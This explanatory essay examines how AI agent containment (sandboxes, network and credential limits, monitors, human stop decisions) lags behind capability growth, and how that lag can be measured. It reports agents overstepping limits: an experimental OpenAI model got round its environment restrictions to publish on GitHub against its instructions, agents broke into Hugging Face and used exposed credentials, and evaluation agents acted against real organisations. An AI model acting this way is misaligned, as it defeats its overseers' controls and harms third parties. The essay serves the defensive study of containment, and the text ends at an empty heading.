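# Does containment keep pace with AI agents? The lag between deployment and safety engineering

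## What is the gap between deployment and containment?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and look for security holes. Because an agent acts on computer systems, the people who run it use containment, which means technical limits, enforced outside the model, on what it can reach and change. They also monitor it so that a person or an automated system can step in. Companies deploy new models and engineers build these protections on separate schedules. The gap between deployment and containment is the lag that can develop when the protections come later.

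Developers describe the problem as one of pace. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that model security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further after incidents of its own, saying that security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend) have to mature faster than capabilities advance.

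### One task and the layers around it

OpenAI asked an experimental model to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public contest. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. After finding a real improvement, it spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on its environment, then published the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as the contest's rules asked. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already borrowed the method.

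An agent with a job like this needs a computer to work on, some contact with other machines, and permission to use them, and each of these calls for a limit.

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which an agent runs its code, and nothing done there should affect anything outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that an engineer setting one up restricts the files the agent can see, its network access, and any credentials beyond those explicitly granted. The paper adds that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it, so an agent that edits files inside the sandbox but calls a tool running outside it is only partly contained. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that only some of its internal agents run in a sandbox.

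Network limits restrict which addresses an agent can reach. A strict limit allows only a connection to the model itself, while a looser one allows a list of approved sites. These limits can fail through simple error. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had left the internet open, even though the model was told it had no access.

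Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of read-only access to a database, which stops an agent from modifying the database directly. This layer is weak when an agent has more permissions than its task requires. It also has a weakness that no single company can fix, because other people leave working credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI found cases in which its agents had used such credentials.

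Monitoring means recording and checking an agent's actions or reasoning. Its effectiveness depends heavily on when the check happens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the summer of 2026 Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A monitor can also miss problems if it reviews too few steps at a time. OpenAI found that an agent's individual steps could each look acceptable while the full sequence led to a result no one would have approved, so it built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence.

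The last check is the person who can stop the run. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has good enough information to judge by, enough time to study it, the power to step in and some way to change what happens next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that decisions sometimes come too fast for human review, and that reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much. An alert also does not guarantee that anyone will stop the run. OpenAI's staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

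Containment needs several layers because any one of them may be missing when it is needed. National cyber agencies recommended combining isolation, strict privileges, continuous monitoring and human approval in joint guidance, which Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarised in May 2026. Anthropic said that in the evaluations behind its July disclosure, it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

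### Three moments of deployment

Deployment usually means a model's release to the public. For agents, measuring the gap from that release starts too late, because a capability comes into use on real computers at three different times.

The earliest stage is training and testing inside the laboratory. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, many of which involve running code on the company's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the beginnings of the incident to training runs in May 2026, two months before the intrusion. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so measuring the gap from public release would leave it out.

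Internal use comes next, when employees give the model real work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the stronger argument that a company's internal systems shape what it later releases and how soon. The same paper finds that current rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a system in daily operation can escape them. Internal use also brings out behaviour that tests miss. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured the failures of some models, including the one that posted to GitHub. OpenAI paused access to that model, then restored limited access with the new monitor in place.

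Public release exposes a model to the most users and the most scrutiny, and some safeguards are strongest at that stage. Anthropic's generally released models run with classifiers, smaller automated systems that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. Strong protection at one stage is weak evidence of protection at another. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By the company's own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

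### Why cyber evaluations run without the usual safeguards

The riskiest tests have the fewest protections because they are meant to measure what a model can do without them. If a classifier blocks a serious cyberattack at the first step, the developer learns little about whether the model could have carried it out. OpenAI ran the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident without its production classifiers to estimate the model's maximal capability, and it uses such estimates to decide which safeguards a released model needs. Customers' safeguards can also fail or be evaded, which is another reason to measure the model's ability without them.

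The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents open internet access in one of its cyber evaluations to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker. In July 2026, some of those agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says this configuration is common practice in frontier evaluations. It acknowledges that the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

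Cyber evaluations are also unusually likely to produce the behaviour that containment has to withstand. Anthropic points out that they reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With the classifiers off, containment depends almost entirely on the sandbox, the network limits and the monitor. A failure in such a test is therefore weak evidence about the product customers use, because its classifiers were not tested, but much better evidence about containment, which was supposed to hold without them.

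The case for testing this way survives the incidents, in my reading of the developers' reasons, only with stronger containment than they had.

### What counts as mature safety engineering

Safety engineering for agents is mature when engineers have specified a safeguard, tested it against the current model and applied it everywhere it is needed, and when the company has a rule for who stops a run. A company that has a sandbox may still have done very little of this.

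Even public standards are still being written. NIST, the US standards institute, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed use cases for its security control overlays, sets of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators are more concrete. They require every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and someone to verify the configuration before each evaluation.

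The words "current model" matter because a barrier can become less effective against agents even if it does not change. OpenAI's restrictions had worked on models that gave up, but failed against one that kept going for an hour. Anthropic now asks evaluators to have the model under test probe the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful but not strong, because the set was small, a replayed agent does not always repeat its misconduct, and the company graded its own results.

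A safeguard's coverage, the share of agent activity it applies to, is separate from its quality. An excellent monitor on half of a company's agents does not make the other half safer.

The two companies also use different stopping rules. Anthropic's new classifier for test environments blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's monitor for internal use pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the person making the decision wants the work finished.

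### Date lag and level gap

People who say that safety is "behind" may mean a date lag or a level gap. The date lag is the time from the first use of a capability to the first safeguard shown to work against it. The level gap is the difference, at a given time, between what agents can do and what existing safeguards have been shown to handle.

The level gap can widen even when the date lag stays the same, so a safety team can respond as promptly as ever and still fall further behind. Suppose, as an invented example, that the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, and that working safeguards always arrive eight months late. When agents can complete eight-hour tasks, safeguards have been shown to work only on two-hour tasks. Four months later, the figures are sixteen hours and four hours. The date lag is still eight months, but the level gap has grown from six hours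 to twelve.

Sienicki and Sienicki supply a notation for the level gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G(t) is C_AI(t) minus C_control(t). C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI systems in a given deployment at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. By definition, G grows if C_AI rises faster than C_control, but the definition is not evidence that this is happening.

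Timing gets an inequality of its own:

τ_AI < τ_response

The left side is the typical time between deployments of consequential capability changes. The right side is the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When the inequality holds, the next change arrives before the response to the last one is ready. G does not necessarily grow, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may wait. Anthropic had a similar mismatch in the spring of 2026, when it was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use.

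Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a widening gap does not prove that safeguards are inadequate, since they may have had margin to spare, and that a constant gap may describe an arrangement that was unsafe from the start. They also caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale. In the invented example, the gap doubled when measured in hours but stayed at two when measured in doublings. A single score could also hide a fatal weakness, because better monitoring could offset an open network in the total. Methods for measuring the gap have to address these problems, which the formula alone does not solve.

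Practitioners make the comparison anyway. Anthropic wrote that by early April 2026 it had determined that its "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", which amounts to a claim that G was rising. The people who made this judgement knew the systems well, and they acted on it even though doing so had drawbacks. It is still a judgement, and there is no published figure for either exposure or defenses.

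### Older versions of the worry

The sociologist William F. Ogburn called the general idea "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He meant the period of maladjustment after material conditions change and before customs, rules and institutions catch up. The standard example is the car, which came into common use before broader roads and traffic rules did. Critics objected early that the theory compared things with no common measure, across intervals that no one could time. In 1959, C. Wright Mills added that talk of a lag presents a judgement about what ought to have changed as a statement about the order of events. Both objections apply to agents. Anyone who calls containment late assumes some standard of adequate containment, and others can check the claim only if the speaker names the safeguard and the test it should have passed.

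David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why acting earlier is hard, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is so entrenched that changing it is difficult and expensive. The prediction problem applies well to agents, as OpenAI's experience with internal use suggests. Entrenchment applies less clearly, because a company can sometimes tighten a software restriction within weeks, though work that has come to depend on agents may be harder to change.

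Collingridge himself recommended taking small, reversible steps and learning quickly while mistakes do little harm. OpenAI defends limited, monitored deployment on much the same grounds. The approach depends on early mistakes staying small and harming only those who chose to run the experiment, but at Hugging Face they harmed someone else.

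## How can the lag be measured?

Researchers can measure the lag between agents and their containment in months, doublings of capability, minutes within a single intrusion, or failures per thousand runs. Each measure needs its own data, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a company may develop safeguards for every new capability within weeks but apply them to only half of its agents.

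### Date lag, with the open cases left in

The date lag is the number of months from a capability's first use to its first working safeguard. Averaging it across past cases makes developers look quicker than they are, because the slowest cases are still open and have no second date to count to. An open case is a capability in use for which nobody has shown a working safeguard.

In three of five invented cases, a working safeguard arrived after 2, 4 and 6 months. The other two still lack one after 5 and 9 months. The first three cases average 4 months, but one of the open cases has already lasted more than twice that long. Including the open cases at their current lengths raises the average to 5.2 months, which is still too low because both will get longer.

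Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a cancer trial ends while some patients are still well. They call the unfinished observations censored. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which lets each patient contribute for as long as the researchers know that the event has not happened. For the date lag, the event is the arrival of a working safeguard. The estimate tracks S, the share of cases still open, which starts at 1 and changes only when a case closes:

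S after = S before × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of cases under observation just before that month, and d is the number that close in it. With the five invented cases the steps are:

| Month | What happens | Cases under observation just before | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One case closes | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 4 | One case closes | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 5 | The record of one open case ends | 3 | 0.6 |
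| 6 | One case closes | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 9 | The record of the other open case ends | 1 | 0.3 |

The median lag is the first month at which the share of cases still open is half or less. That is month 6, compared with 4 months when only closed cases are counted. The case that has been open for 5 months counts in full at months 2 and 4, then drops out of the calculation without being treated as a success or a failure.

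Open cases also distort trends. By the end of 2026, a case that began in June 2026 can have closed only if it took six months or less, while a case from 2024 has had at least two years to close. The average lag for closed cases would therefore seem to shrink in the most recent years even if developers had not become any faster.

The main weakness is the small number of cases, because a median lag from a handful of incidents deserves little confidence. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting off a Kaplan-Meier plot once fewer than five patients remain in a group. By that rule, the invented curve should end after its first step. If the case that closed at 6 months had stayed open, the curve would have stopped at 0.6 and there would be no median.

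The method also assumes that a case's disappearance from the record is unrelated to its prospects. This is reasonable for a case that is open only because the count stopped today. It is much less reasonable when a developer withdraws a model, because the developer may have done so after failing to find a safeguard. Clark and colleagues warn that standard methods are invalid in such situations, and give the example of a patient who leaves a trial because the drug is toxic.

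### The level gap in doublings

A safeguard can also fall behind because nobody has tested it recently. The level gap captures this, and the time horizon gives a rough unit for measuring it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, defines a model's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model has a predicted 50 per cent chance of completing.

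As an illustration, suppose that engineers last tested a safeguard on agents with a 4-hour horizon, and that agents now reach 16 hours. The gap in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(16 ÷ 4) = 2 doublings

If the horizon doubles every four months, agents passed the tested level eight months ago. That figure measures the age of the evidence, so engineers might need much more or much less than eight months to catch up. They could even close the gap in a day by rerunning the test and finding that the safeguard still holds.

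Doublings of the horizon measure the lag better than hours do, because the number of doublings stays constant when the growth rate and the lag in months are both constant. If growth speeds up, the number rises for the same lag in months. An eight-month lag is one doubling when the horizon doubles every eight months, and two when it doubles every four.

The 8-month estimate above is less exact than it looks, because its inputs are uncertain. Writing for METR (2026), one of the main contributors to its original time-horizon paper noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper appeared. At that rate, horizons double every three and a half months, and the estimate would fall to 7 months. The same researcher thinks many readers overstate the precision of the measurements. METR (2026) later fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to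 20 per cent and earlier ones by less. If the full correction applied to the 16-hour figure and none of it to the 4-hour figure, the gap would shrink from 2 doublings to about 1.7, and from 8 months to less than 7, even though no agent or safeguard had changed.

Some errors do cancel out. METR says its human timings are probably too long, because the people it times know less about a task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. If the timings are too long by the same proportion at 4 hours and at 16, the number of doublings between them stays the same.

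The larger problem is that longer tasks are only a rough proxy for harder containment. A 16-hour horizon measures how long a task would take a person. It is a poor guide to how long an agent would run, so a monitoring team cannot use it to estimate how much activity it will have to review. The 50 per cent success rate is enough to make a model useful for programming, but it is too high a threshold for judging containment. A model that gets out of its sandbox once in a thousand attempts is already a containment problem if the developer runs it many thousands of times.

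Containment also depends on factors that the horizon doesn't measure. A sandbox with no network connection may be as hard to escape for a 16-hour agent as for a 4-hour one. An agent with an unchanged horizon becomes harder to contain if someone gives it broader credentials, or if training makes it more persistent. The horizon is still linked to the difficulty of containment, since longer tasks tend to involve more steps, more tools and more chances to meet an obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a proper comparison would express capability in terms of the demands it places on a particular safeguard. For a sandbox, that means measuring how well the current model can escape from sandboxes, which is a different test from METR's.

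### The race between an intruder and an alarm

Months and doublings do not tell a security team whether it could stop an intrusion already under way. The security author Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out a way to judge that. In Times Higher Education he recalled working out the idea with a companion on bar napkins, while their hosts in Warsaw were five hours late. The rule is:

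P > D + R

P is protection time, how long the barrier would delay an intruder. D is detection time, from the start of a failure until someone able to stop it recognizes it. R is response time, from that recognition until the failure stops. Protection holds if P is longer than D and R combined. P and D both have to be measured from the intruder's first attempt, because P has already run out by the time the intruder is through the barrier.

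Schwartau explains the rule with a jewellery shop. The window gives no protection against a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second and the thieves assume that the police need two minutes to arrive, so they expect to have 121 seconds to steal. His example for a computer network allows 10 seconds to detect an intrusion, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a place where they can act, and 2 minutes to fix the problem. This gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and Schwartau asks administrators how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

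In a hypothetical example for agents, a particular model would need 3 hours to escape its sandbox. A live monitor raises an alert after 5 minutes and an engineer stops the run 40 minutes later, so protection holds. If the company instead reviews transcripts overnight and recognises the problem after 10 hours, protection fails, however careful the reviewers are. If a new model needs only 30 minutes to escape, protection fails even with the live monitor, because detecting the problem and stopping the run still takes 45 minutes. Escape times of this order are plausible, since the OpenAI model that published its contest result on GitHub took about an hour to get around its restrictions.

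What usually goes missing is a value for P. Schwartau calls protection unmeasurable and recommends setting it to zero, which leaves the exposure time:

E = D + R

An agent's developer can do somewhat better by having the model probe its own sandbox under supervision, as Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do. But each timing covers only one run, and across thousands of runs the quickest escape matters more than the average one. Exposure time is easier to obtain, because a company can reconstruct it from its logs after an incident, but it doesn't reflect improvements to the sandbox. It also has to be read alongside the damage an intruder can do per minute, which probably differs between one burglar and several hundred agents working at once.

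The rule also depends on someone responding. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the alert of June 27, and R is undefined when nobody acts. Schwartau advises agreeing in advance, with management's approval, that a given condition triggers a given reaction. That at least removes the delay of deciding who may order a shutdown.

### Coverage and failure rate

Fast detection is of little use for agents that nobody monitors. A measurement therefore needs both a safeguard's coverage, meaning the share of agents it applies to, and its failure rate on those agents. Multiplying coverage by the success rate gives a first estimate of the safeguard's overall effectiveness. For example, if a hypothetical monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but runs on only half of a company's agents, it catches about 50 per cent of all harmful actions. A cruder monitor that catches 85 per cent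 but runs on 90 per cent of the agents catches about 77 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly, but they may well be concentrated in unmonitored activity, since the riskiest evaluations are the ones that developers run with safeguards removed. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer says what it is a share of. A figure for customers' sessions leaves out training runs, and a figure for all sessions can be high even if one dangerous test environment is unmonitored.

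Failure rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic reports that the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, catches roughly 83 per cent of "overeager behaviors" before they execute, so about one in six gets through. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, Anthropic gives two figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A buyer who sees only the first figure will underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of at least fifty. Resistance to repeated attacks has to be tested separately, because it cannbe calculated from the single-attempt rate. A hundred independent attempts at exactly 0.1 per cent would succeed about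 9.5 per cent of the time, rather than the 5 to 6 per cent measured.

When a test finds no failures, a developer can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, it is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

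After 300 failure-free runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which comes to 0.99 per cent here. A safeguard with a failure rate of 1 per cent would complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. If the company then lets agents do 30,000 runs, that rate would mean about 300 failures. The true number may be far smaller, even zero, but the test does not rule out 300. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 runs, the company would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

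*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug safety, says researchers must first ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. Similarly, if a monitor reviews only a sample of an agent's transcripts, a count of zero means only that it detected no failures in that sample. It is also doubtful that the runs are independent, because 300 runs of one task in one environment may amount to a single test repeated 300 times, and agents that communicate with each other can share what one of them finds. The count should also restart with each new model, because clean runs by an earlier model put no limit on the failure rate of a later one.

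### Grading a sandbox layer by layer

Running 30,000 tests is expensive, and a customer choosing a sandbox may not be able to run any. The customer can grade the sandbox's design instead. In August 2025, UK AISI published a protocol that classifies an evaluation's isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the protection of the host computer, and the network.

A more detailed scheme appeared in March 2026, when a software developer who blogs as georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed scoring seven layers separately. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4, and a second score from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust the control. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the strength scale:

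- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit depends on cooperation, and a program inside the sandbox can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit. The program inside cannot bypass it, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit and nothing can undo it once it is in place.
- 4: whatever needs protecting is absent from the sandbox, as when an agent works on a machine with no network device.

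The author scored 26 products. Two of them are E2B, a cloud sandbox, and Warden, a tool for enforcing policies on what agents do. Their strength scores, separately and together, are shown below.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host computer | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, disk and processing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
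| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of destructive actions | none | 2 | 2 |
| Logging and audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column takes the higher score at each layer, which is the taxonomy's rule for combining products. The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for particular threats. To count as protected against data theft, a sandbox needs at least 2 for files, for the network and for credentials. Warden passes with strengths that add up to 12, while E2B, with a total of 16, fails because of its credentials score. This is an example of the danger that Sienicki and Sienicki see in a single total. The taxonomy likewise says that a common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

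Taking the higher score is optimistic, however, because it is correct only if the stronger control applies to everything the agent does. If the agent can call a tool outside the sandbox, the sandbox's score does not apply to that action.

The scores are provisional. The author marked the first version as awaiting community review, and nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on testing, according to a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, a software company. The article also says that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, and that a product can score well for logging and still take days to alert anyone to a problem. In the terms of Schwartau's rule, the taxonomy grades the barrier but leaves out D and R.

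TechRadar also tried to grade the environment that OpenAI's agents left in July 2026, using only public disclosures, but mostly could not. It put the network at about 2 and credentials at 0 or 1. Control of actions was also 0 or 1, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure maximum capability. OpenAI described the separation from the host as "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism, and its account did not cover files or resource limits. Even when outsiders cannot assign a grade, they can use the scheme to identify exactly what information to ask for.

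The strength score also depends only on the type of barrier, not on the agent it contains, which is a more serious limit for measuring a lag. A network barrier scored 2 keeps that score even if this year's model gets through it far more often than last year's did. Grades can therefore show whether containment is improving, but not whether it is improving fast enough. Measuring that requires a failure rate against the current model.

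### Choices that change the answer

Even with perfect records, two people can disagree about whether a safeguard was late, because they may compare different dates. In this invented example, a capability first appears in a training run in January, employees start using it in March, and the public gets it in June. Researchers publish a prototype safeguard in April. The developer has it running on its own agents in August, and it passes an independent test the following February. The table gives the date lag in months for each pair of dates.

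| Clock starts at | Prototype published | In use at the developer | Independent test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Use by employees | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Public release | −2 | 2 | 8 |

The results range from two months early to thirteen months late. A defender of the developer would choose the result in the lower left corner, and a critic would choose the one in the upper right.

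The meaning of "available" changes along a row. A published prototype proves that a method exists, but it protects nobody until engineers build it into a system that agents use. Even then, a safeguard that works inside one company may remain unavailable to the smaller firms that buy its models. The date of use is therefore the better choice for studying containment in practice, and the safeguard's coverage should be stated alongside it.

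Measuring the lag requires a numerical standard for "reliable". Claude Code's auto mode, at 83 per cent, would close a case under an 80 per cent standard but not under a 90 per cent one. A stricter standard also takes longer to prove, since showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 runs without a failure, compared with 300 for a rate below 1 per cent. Clark and colleagues advise medical researchers to choose an end-point that nobody can misclassify, such as death from any cause rather than death from one disease. The nearest equivalent for agents is a published test, with a stated pass mark, run against a named model. If a later model fails the same test, whoever keeps the record has to decide whether to reopen the old case or start a new one.

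For containment inside a laboratory, the lag should be measured from the first training run, but outsiders seldom learn that date until after an incident. Public release is easier to date. The lag also depends on which developer is measured. Suppose one company releases a capability in June and has a working safeguard by August, and a second company releases the same capability in September but has no safeguard until March. The lag from the first release by any company to the first safeguard by any company is two months. The second company's own lag is six months, and its customers gain nothing from the first company's earlier safeguard.

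## How fast do more capable agents arrive?

A safeguard that takes six months to build has to work on the agents in use when it is finished. By METR's measurements, the length of software task that the best agent could complete more than quadrupled between early November 2025 and early May 2026. Other data show slower growth, and anyone deciding how often to retest a sandbox or a monitor needs to know which rate to plan for.

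### From task times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

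An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A security team therefore can't assume that a task is too hard for an agent just because it is longer than the agent's horizon.

The first four rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's later numbers and puts Opus 4.5 slightly lower, at about 4.9 hours.

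| Model | Added to METR's tracker | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | |

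The last row is vague because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR can estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time only if the agent fails often enough on long tasks, and by January the newest models were failing few of them. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

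METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

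### Seven months, four months or 89 days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculated the best-known doubling time, about seven months, from models released since 2019. METR's January update gave the same doubling time for the whole period but much shorter ones for recent years. AISI made its own fit to METR's data in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using the 80 per cent horizon. The last column shows how much longer tasks would become during a six-month project at each rate.

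| Doubling time | Models behind it | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR) | Leading models since 2019, with older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 1.9 times |
| 131 days (METR) | Models since 2023 | 2.6 times |
| 4.2 months (AISI) | Leading models since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 2.7 times |
| 89 days (METR) | Models since 2024 | 4.1 times |

Estimates of the pace differ mostly because they start from different dates. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found that progress on several measures of capability sped up in 2024, around when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A trend that starts in 2019 averages the slower years with the faster ones.

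The 89-day figure is the least reliable. METR published no confidence interval for it, and the change of tasks and testing software had just lowered it from 109 days. METR's March 2026 correction would raise it, because the correction cut recent horizons the most.

Estimates of the doubling time hold up better than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling a task's length also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, after which difficulty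 rises steadily. GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes fell within that flat range, so part of the growth since 2023 was easier to achieve than it looks.

Four months is the most sensible rate to plan with because it reflects recent models and is close to both METR's figure since 2023 and AISI's fit.

### Cyber skill

To get out of a sandbox, an agent needs to find and use weaknesses in computer systems, and AISI's cyber tasks test this ability. AISI defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

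In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 when any single model was left out. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two are an exception or the start of a faster trend, and these tasks can hardly show which. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

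AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The networks had no defences and the agent started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would do against a monitored system.

The version tested also matters. AISI had previously reported on an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during development, which did less well. A safeguard that passed its test against "Mythos Preview" may have faced a weaker agent than the one now in use under the same name.

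### New leaders during a six-month project

Between April 2025 and May 2026, nine models in turn set a record for the longest horizon on METR's tracker, based on METR's estimates at the time. The records came an average of 50 days apart. At that rate, roughly three or four models would take the lead during a six-month project.

More capable agents arrive at uneven intervals. A team that built a monitor between late April and late October 2025 would have seen two new leaders, Grok 4 and GPT-5, while the longest horizon rose from 2 hours to 3.6. A team that started in mid-November and finished in mid-May 2026 would have seen five new leaders, while the horizon rose from 3.6 hours to at least 16. Planning one retest halfway through would have been reasonable in the first period but badly inadequate in the second.

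The real number of new leaders may be higher, because METR does not measure every release. Its tracker still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in August 2026. OpenAI then began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, when thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* compared the new model with Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

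### Use inside the laboratories

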